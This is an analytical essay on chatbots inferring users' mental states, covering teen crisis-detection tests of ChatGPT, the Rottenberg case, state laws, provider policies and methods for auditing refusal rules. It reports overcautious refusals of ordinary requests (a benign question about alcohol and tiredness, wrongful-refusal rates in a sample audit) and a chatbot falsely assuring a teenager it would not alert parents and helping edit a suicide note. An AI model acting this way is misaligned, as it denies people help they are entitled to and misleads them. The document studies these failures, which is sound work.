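| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
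| A crisis line, on suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| A crisis line, on depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |

A model can detect a crisis and still reply without a crisis line. After the launch, 94% of the replies told the teenager to involve an adult and 78% used urgent language, so the model had often detected the danger but left out the number. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them. Lowering the threshold for detecting a crisis would not fix the missing phone numbers, and it would add more unnecessary ones.

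Detection also became harder because fewer replies contained questions. Before the launch, almost every reply to a prompt that warranted a referral contained one, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterward, only 13% did. Clinicians ask such questions because they can't tell from the text so far how urgent the danger is. A chatbot that doesn't ask has to rely on whatever the teenager happened to write.

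OpenAI told Fried that the tests don't reflect how the safeguards work in practice, and that it displayed more crisis lines to under-18s over the same period, according to its own larger-scale data. The two findings could both be right, because the total can rise if more teenagers use ChatGPT or more of them are in distress, even while the share of crises that get a crisis line falls. The institute's comparison is also limited because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the institute didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

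These protections don't help a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult. Testers spent seven days posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version, even when they said they were 13. The test may have ended too early, because OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, but a teenager in crisis may need the protections sooner.

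Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved in how they handled explicit suicide and self-harm content, but still missed signs of other mental health conditions common among young people.

### A woman who told only ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". According to NPR, her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had told "Harry", her name for a ChatGPT therapist, in a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages that her friend found on her laptop months later.

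She disclosed her suicide risk, so ChatGPT did not have to infer it. ChatGPT recognized enough to recommend 988, though nobody knows whether she contacted it. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that it also helped edit her suicide note. The main problem was that nobody outside the conversation learned what she had said, and a more sensitive classifier would not have changed that. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a person trained in assessing suicide risk, and that these tools don't provide it.

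OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT now recognizes indirect cues and signs that emerge over time, refuses requests for harmful information and points people toward crisis lines and people they trust. Those changes address the editing of the note, but ChatGPT would not have alerted her parents or therapist, because parental alerts cover only teenagers with linked accounts.

Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has refused without the users' consent. On suicide more generally, he said the company relies on experts but that "experts also aren't sure what to do". Reiley called this "either disingenuous or misinformed", since researchers have been asking for this kind of data.

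Her proposal would supply text from people whose outcome is known, which most research on suicide risk lacks. Conversations from people who died can show what a system would have missed. But to build a good detector, researchers would also need conversations from people who wrote similar things and survived, so that they could measure how many false alerts it would send. Researchers can ask those people for consent.

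### What New York and California require

New York's law came first, and California's is more detailed.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Covers | AI companions designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue | Chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many interactions, with exceptions such as customer service bots |
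| Detection | A protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm that users express | A protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm |
| Response | Refer the user to a crisis service on detection | Refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service |
| Publication | None | Details of the protocol on the company's website |
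| Reporting | None | From July 1, 2027, a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

California's main duty is for companies to refer people who express suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't use the word "detect" for this duty, but a company can't carry it out without some way of recognizing those people. The yearly report must describe how the company detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and the law requires evidence-based methods of measuring them.

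Both laws cover what users express, so neither clearly requires a company to infer danger from something like the checklist for the cat. Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or requires a company to tell a parent, a reviewer or the police. They require a supportive reply, which is also the step where false alarms do the least harm.

It is somewhat unclear whether the definitions cover general chatbots. California's may well cover ChatGPT, because it can meet a user's social needs, as Rottenberg's conversations show. New York's is narrower because it requires a system to have all three listed features.

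California's report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, without any personal information. Like OpenAI's rising total, that number alone can't show whether a system works, because a company could double it by lowering its threshold. A regulator would learn more from a random sample of conversations, flagged and unflagged, that clinicians had rated independently.

### Objections to detection

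One objection to alerts is that people will stop confiding in chatbots. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots are free, always available and don't judge, so they appeal to people who feel they would burden others. Some of those people may be avoiding humans because humans might act on what they hear. In the table, a threshold that flags 0.1% of safe conversations finds 464 of every 1,000 at-risk people. If news of the alerts led a third of the 1,000 to say nothing, the system would find about 309, and the 333 who stayed silent would also miss the chatbot's supportive reply. Nobody in these sources has measured how many people would react this way.

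The objection applies mainly to alerts and police calls, since changing the chatbot's reply doesn't inform anyone else. A company can also reduce the damage by saying in advance who may be told and when. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT assured a teenager that it wouldn't contact the parents, although alerts were turned on. A teenager who believed that and then saw an alert arrive would have little reason to confide again.

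Contacting the wrong person can be dangerous, whether that person is a police officer or a parent. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and said he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting her father might have made things worse. Letting users choose an emergency contact would avoid this problem for many people, but not for those who have nobody to name. A company could also have a trained counselor contact the user first, and call the police only when the user is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them in time.

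A safety summary is a written statement that someone may be suicidal, and a leak or a court order could expose it. OpenAI keeps these summaries "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long. According to Cox, OpenAI tries to remove personal information before contractors see conversations but admits that sensitive details can get through.

The usual reply is that a system must keep some record to track risk across conversations. The institute tested a case where privacy and safety conflict. A tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, and also suggested talking to an adult. The institute treated the deletion as a safety failure, because under OpenAI's rules ChatGPT shouldn't help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. Deletion might be the right response if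 an adult made the same request. One compromise is to let adults delete their ordinary memories immediately, but keep a short safety note that expires on a published date and isn't used for advertising or model training.

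## When a model should answer and when it should refuse

A rule on inferring mental states could apply to forming an estimate, stating it or acting on it. Suppose the relative who received the Sunday message asks a chatbot to draft a reply. The chatbot forms an estimate if its internal calculations track how low the sender seems. It states the estimate if it tells the relative that the sender may be depressed. It acts on the estimate if it drafts a gentler reply than it would for someone with flu, even if it never mentions depression.

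Refusal mainly controls what a model states. By the time a model declines to answer, it has already processed the text, and whatever it picked up can still affect the rest of the conversation. Even a very simple system can pick up something about the writer. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type on the site. They turned each comment into numbers with a small embedding model, then trained basic classifiers to predict the traits from those numbers. The final run covered more than a million comments.

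The researchers measured how far the classifiers' F1 exceeded that of always guessing the most common group. The average improvement was about 0.25 for gender and for being from the US, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality traits. These are modest results. If two groups are the same size, always guessing one of them gives an F1 of 0.33 (averaged over both groups) and tossing a coin gives 0.50, so an improvement of 0.25 means a score of only about 0.58. The researchers had dropped the least promising combinations of trait and forum, which raises the averages. Some writers also disclosed the trait outright, as in "I'm a single male", so it didn't have to be inferred.

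Agarwalla and Sayer write that developers train large language models not to infer such traits. They did not test any chatbot, however, and none of the traits they studied was a mental state. Their results support the narrower point that numbers computed from ordinary comments contain some information about the writer. Teaching a chatbot to decline a question doesn't remove that information.

Banning models from estimating people's mental states would be hard to enforce and often undesirable. New York requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts that users express, and a chatbot that couldn't distinguish grief from irritation would write worse replies. A model can also refuse a request to rank job applicants by mood, but a refusal rule doesn't stop mood from influencing a ranking when nobody asked for it to.

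### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish rules for customers, and they differ considerably on inference.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring health or other sensitive traits | Banned as a way of evaluating or classifying individuals | No general ban, but limits on collecting health data and on building profiles | No specific rule |
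| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned in every setting, with the same exceptions | No specific rule |
| Decisions in hiring and insurance | Human review | Review by a qualified person, and the applicant must know that AI was involved | Human supervision of decisions that harm someone's rights |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to classify people by their behavior or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". The policies don't define a sensitive attribute, but it would be odd to exclude mental health. The clause has no exception for consent, so a literal reading would stop a university from estimating volunteers' PHQ-8 scores unless OpenAI approved the project as a special case. It appears in a passage about the privacy of others, so it probably isn't meant for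 someone who asks about their own diary.

OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists emotion inference at work and in education among the practices the Act prohibits. OpenAI's own ban isn't restricted to biometric data, as the Act's is, so it could also cover a recruiter who infers distress from an interview transcript. It is unclear whether depression counts as an emotion under OpenAI's ban or Anthropic's rule, since depression is an illness that lasts for weeks and "emotion" usually means a passing state.

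The usage policies bind customers, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models should behave. The October 2025 version tells them not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, and adds that whether information is private "depends in part on context". Its examples concern phone numbers, home addresses and similar facts, and it doesn't say whether the rule covers a condition the model would have to guess. It also lets models transform some sensitive content supplied by the user, but it is unclear whether estimating a friend's mood from pasted messages counts as transforming them. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec at least twice, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the privacy rule.

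OpenAI also says in its privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from an archive of company terms. This wording doesn't rule out inferences from data that don't look sensitive, such as "awake since three".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It bans systems "used to infer emotions of a natural person, except for medical or safety reasons". It allows journalism, anonymized analysis and analysis that people have agreed to, provided nobody uses them for a forbidden purpose. The policy doesn't define whose medical reasons count. A clinic that screens its own patients presumably qualifies, but an insurer that wants to set prices based on illness might claim the exception too.

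Anthropic's policy also treats assessing a mental health condition as high-risk. A company that builds an assessment app on Claude must have a qualified person review each assessment before the user receives it. The policy doesn't specify who would review the assessment when someone asks Claude about their own diary, since that person is both the customer and the recipient. General information about a condition and wellness advice on sleep or stress are exempt.

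Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. It warns that "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", so a reviewer can't use the document as evidence of what Claude does.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars customers from tracking or monitoring people without consent, and from automating harmful decisions in areas such as employment and insurance without human supervision, but it doesn't mention inferring traits. It allows exceptions for scientific and educational work. An older version barred content with adverse impacts on people related to "sensitive or protected characteristics". Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. If so, Google might still act against a customer who profiles people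 by illness, but the customer couldn't learn that from the current text. The older clause remains in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its medical models.

All three companies require human review in hiring and insurance, but a reviewer who sees only a ranked list can approve it without learning that applicants' mood affected the order. Researchers, meanwhile, may not know whether the rules allow careful work. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of five providers in November 2025 and found large differences in how strict and specific they were, with particular complications for psychological studies.

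### The case for refusing by default

One position is that a model should refuse to estimate the mental state of anyone except the user, unless that person has agreed. The person being discussed isn't there to explain that, for example, a colicky baby is keeping them awake, and may never learn that the conversation took place. The model also can't check who is asking, and a worried sister and a controlling former partner could paste in the same messages with the same question. Since a wrong or unwelcome label harms someone outside the conversation, the user has little reason to be careful.

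This rule depends on whose text it is, which a model can't verify any better than it can verify a purpose. Anyone can paste in another person's diary and claim to have written it. The Model Spec deals with a similar problem in political persuasion. Models should not tailor arguments even to a user who asks to be persuaded, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Applying that reasoning to mental states would mean refusing people who ask about their own diaries, even though they have the best claim to an answer.

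Supporters of default refusal can reasonably accept that some people will lie to get around it, because the rule doesn't have to stop every liar to be useful. Some lies are also hard to sustain. For example, a recruiter with 200 cover letters can't plausibly claim to have written them all.

### The case for answering by default

The opposite position is that refusal achieves little, because people can get the estimate elsewhere. Lin's 880 set-ups all used open models, which anyone can download and run without a company's rules. On this view, refusal mostly burdens people who ask openly and for good reasons. OpenAI's Model Spec uses a similar argument for shoplifting. The model may tell a shop owner which methods thieves use, although a thief could ask the same question, and OpenAI treats any resulting theft as human misuse rather than model misbehavior.

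An honest answer may even deter misuse better than a refusal. A recruiter who learns that cover letters can't show who is depressed, and that most of the people flagged would be well, has a reason to drop the idea. If the model only refuses, the recruiter may assume it could have identified the depressed applicants.

But the argument that people can make these inferences without a chatbot applies more to a determined company than to a busy manager. Training a classifier takes labeled examples, and running an open model takes some skill, whereas a chatbot answers in seconds. How much harm a refusal prevents depends on what share of users give up rather than switch to another tool, and there seems to be no good evidence about that share. A chatbot also explains its estimates fluently, which can make a weak guess more persuasive than a bare score would be.

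### The case for judging by context

A third position is to decide by purpose, consent and consequence. It draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, people object to information moving only when it breaks the norms of the setting where they shared it. To judge a flow of information, one asks whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves, such as in confidence or for sale.

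A patient writes to her clinic, in confidence, that she has been waking at four, so that somebody can help her. If the clinic passes her sentence to a life insurer, the recipient and the terms change, and most patients would call that a breach. Inference complicates this because she never told the clinic she was depressed. A nurse who infers depression from her message still acts within the norms under which she sent it, since patients expect clinics to interpret their symptoms, but a stranger who infers it from a leaked copy does not.

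Existing norms can be bad, however. Employers have used personality tests for decades, but that alone doesn't make it fair to reject people for pessimism. A model should therefore consider consequences separately. If somebody would lose a job or insurance because of an illness, common practice alone shouldn't determine whether the model answers.

Users can lie about purpose and consent, which is a harder objection to judging by context. But a model often doesn't need to rely on the user's account, because the request itself shows how the output will be used. A ranked list of applicants is for deciding whom to reject, whatever the recruiter says about wellbeing. Judging by context works well in such cases. It is weakest when two users want the same paragraph for opposite reasons, as with the sister and the former partner. The model then needs an answer that would help the sister without giving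 much to the former partner.

### Six requests

The table applies each position to six requests.

| Request | Refuse by default | Answer by default | Judge by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about their own diary | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A worried user pastes in a friend's messages | Refuse to estimate, but help the user to respond | Answer | Discuss the signs without giving a verdict |
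| A researcher submits texts from consenting volunteers | Answer | Answer | Answer if the consent covers this use |
| A recruiter wants applicants ranked by emotional stability | Refuse | Answer, with the error rates | Refuse |
| An insurer wants applicants' posts checked for depression | Refuse | Answer, with the error rates | Refuse |
| A user asks whether a politician's speeches show depression | Refuse | Answer | Describe the language, but refuse to diagnose |

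In the diary case, the only dispute is about how the model should answer. It can point to the passages that resemble symptoms, explain what else might account for them, and then offer the PHQ-9 for the user to fill in. The user's own answers then replace the model's inference, and they are usually far more accurate than an estimate from ordinary writing.

When a user asks about a **friend's messages**, a verdict on the friend's mental state adds little to what the user already suspects. The user needs to know what to do next, and a model can help with that under any of the three positions. It can identify the messages that would worry most people, suggest asking the friend directly, and help word the question. This also largely addresses the problem of the controlling former partner, who would get no diagnosis to use against anyone. If the friend has written that they want to die, the model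 should treat the message as a disclosure, since there is nothing to infer, and explain how to get urgent help.

Consent to research can be much narrower than a researcher assumes. *Introducing ELLIPS*, by Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, offers a framework for research that infers psychiatric conditions from language. The framework turns seven principles (autonomy, beneficence, justice, responsible scientific inference, credit allocation, transparency and social responsibility) into questions about each stage of a project. Under autonomy, for example, researchers should tell participants who will use their data, how, and whether the data will be published. They should also consider whether the original texts could be reconstructed from the trained model.

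Rocca and colleagues want researchers to choose targets that would help a clinician. They cite a 2023 study whose models reached an F1 of up to 0.9 when separating people with one diagnosis from people with no psychiatric condition, but no higher than 0.5 when choosing between several diagnoses, which is the harder task clinicians face. Estimates of particular symptoms would therefore be more useful than a bare diagnosis, and would leave the judgment to the clinician. They also warn about dual use, because someone could use a model built for a clinic to profile people. Consent from the volunteers who supplied the training data does not cover the people who are later profiled with the model.

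A dataset can also record less about its writers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labels sentences for traits such as gender, parental status and personality, but the labels describe what a sentence expresses, not who wrote it. A researcher could similarly label a sentence as hopeless without labeling its writer as depressed. This is less intrusive, but it can't show whether hopeless sentences come from depressed people.

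The positions differ most on the recruiter and the insurer. For the recruiter, refusing to rank applicants by inferred mental state is the better rule, though the model can still offer to help compare them on skills the job requires. Someone who favors answering by default can argue that the wrong lies in the rejection, which disability law already restricts in hiring, and that the model only supplied a weak estimate with its error rate. But a recruiter with plenty of applicants loses little by rejecting a good one, so a warning that most flags are false may not affect the decision. Insurers, by contrast, may lawfully consider some health information, but they have better sources than posts that applicants wrote for other readers.

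A model can analyze a politician's public speeches without breaching anyone's confidence, but it should not diagnose the politician from them. The American Psychiatric Association has long told its members not to offer professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. Speeches are also poor evidence, because speechwriters may have written most of the text. The Model Spec allows information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm, but an inferred illness is not public and could well cause harm. A model can still report that a politician's speeches have become shorter or more negative over five years, which readers can check.

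All the positions favor answering in the diary case and for research with proper consent, so none supports a model that refuses every question about mental states. They also differ less about the recruiter than the table suggests. None defends secretly rejecting applicants because they seem depressed, but they disagree about whether having the model refuse is a good way to prevent it.

### How models respond now

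Little direct evidence exists on how often current models comply with such requests. Studies of accuracy offer indirect evidence, since researchers had little trouble getting estimates from commercial models. In Wang and colleagues' study, for instance, GPT-5.4 gave an estimate of distress for 230 of the 240 simulated users. But a research prompt about invented people is very different from a recruiter's question about real ones, so this result doesn't show how the model would treat the six requests above.

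The Model Spec says that a model may refuse a request in one framing but give the same information in another. For example, it may describe common shoplifting methods to a shop owner who wants to watch for them, but not to someone who wants to shoplift. By the same logic, a model might refuse to tell a manager whether a named employee is depressed, but explain how managers can support staff who are struggling.

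Instructions can also change the content of a refusal. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) studied requests about suicide and self-harm, substance use, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. They gave an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, either a minimal instruction or a long one based on crisis counseling, and another model scored its replies to 500 prompts. The average score was 71.9 out of 100 with the minimal instruction and 92.0 with the long one. Part of this gain came from overlap between the long instruction and the scoring, since the instruction told the model to mention sources of help and one of the four criteria was whether it had done so.

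The researchers also trained the model on ideal refusals instead of relying on the instruction. It then refused and referred people to help almost every time, but its replies became less relevant to what people had asked, and the training carried over poorly to other kinds of request. None of the prompts asked the model to infer anyone's mental state, but the result suggests that a model trained to refuse such inferences might learn to produce the refusal without learning when it applies.

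### How refusals feel to people in distress

In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated the effects of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. With so few people and such varied ratings, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Participants rated long-term effects (4.07) higher than immediate ones (3.49). The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the ratings don't describe refusals in general.

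In the interviews, users described what can go wrong. When one man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it had when he was young, the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to speak to a doctor. He felt unsupported and began to wonder what the system would do with his information. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, said that a refusal felt like losing a friend, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. A woman with a disability found suggestions to take a walk outside upsetting, and was wary of the 988 crisis line because a call might bring the police.

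A refusal can reveal what the model has inferred. If someone describes a bad week and the chatbot suddenly switches to stock phrases and a phone number, the person can tell that the system has classified them as at risk. The woman with a disability felt shamed by blunt refusals but preferred them to a gentle change of subject, because she could at least tell what had happened. One professional warned that a person who already feels hopeless may take any refusal as proof that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

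Users and professionals suggested, among other things, asking what the person means before refusing, explaining the system's limits in advance, and blaming refusals on those limits instead of on the user. A clarifying question would have been enough for the man who mentioned alcohol. It would also help with the friend's messages, where the model could naturally ask, "What are you hoping to do?"

These findings concern people who wanted support for themselves, so they apply to the diary writer and, to some extent, to the worried friend. They don't show that refusing a recruiter does comparable harm. A company could therefore tolerate more wrongful refusals of recruiters than of diary writers.

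### Testing a refusal rule

A reviewer has to test a model to find out whether it follows its company's published rule. The basic test is a pair of requests with the same text and nearly the same wording, one permitted and one forbidden. For example, the user might ask about "my diary from March" in one and "my employee's diary from March" in the other. If the model answers both or refuses both, it isn't following the rule.

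Suppose a reviewer tests 200 such pairs and gets these results:

| | Forbidden request refused | Forbidden request answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted request answered | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| Permitted request refused | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The model wrongly refused 30 of the permitted requests (15%) and wrongly answered 40 of the forbidden ones (20%). A reviewer needs both rates because a model that refused everything would make no errors on forbidden requests. The model tested here followed the rule on both requests in only 136 pairs (68%).

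The practical effect of these rates depends on who is asking. If 9,500 of 10,000 real requests were permissible, this model would wrongly refuse 1,425 of them and correctly block 400 of the other 500. That is between three and four wrongful refusals for each correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on which people the model turns away.

Several details can distort the count:

- A reply such as "I can't diagnose anyone, but this does sound like depression" contains the inference, so it should count as an answer.
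- The reviewer should add versions in which the user lies about who wrote the text, to find out how easily people can get around the rule.
- Even a perfect result has limits. If a model answers none of 200 forbidden requests, its true rate of wrong answers could still be as high as about 1.5%.
- When another model scores the replies, the choice of judge matters. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their own makers' published rules. It mainly uses each maker's own model as the judge, but also tries judges from other companies, which could catch errors that a company's own models share.

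None of this detects an inference that a model uses without stating it. To test for that, a reviewer can write pairs of job applications with the same qualifications and add a few implied signs of low mood to one application in each pair, such as a remark about not having slept properly since spring. Without mentioning mental health, the reviewer then asks the model to rank the applicants. The reviewer should also randomize the names and the order of the applications. If the signs have no effect, the application without them should win about half the time. With 400 pairs, chance alone would usually keep that win rate between 45% and 55%, so 60% would be strong evidence of an effect.

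A remark about sleep makes an application longer and less formal, and the model might mark it down for that, so the comparison application should include an equally irrelevant remark, perhaps about a broken boiler. People should also check that the comparison text reveals nothing about the writer's mental state. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators read posts that did not explicitly state the writer's politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Among the 120 posts that passed an automatic filter, the annotators could still infer a trait in 8.8% of the checks, and in 18.3% of those for gender and for marital status.

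Asking the model why it preferred one applicant can't replace this test, because a model's explanation often doesn't match the process behind its decision. The test can't show whether the model inferred that an applicant was depressed or just marked down gloomy sentences. That difference matters to the engineers who have to fix the problem, but the applicant loses the interview either way, so the reviewer should record a failure without waiting for the engineers to find out which happened.
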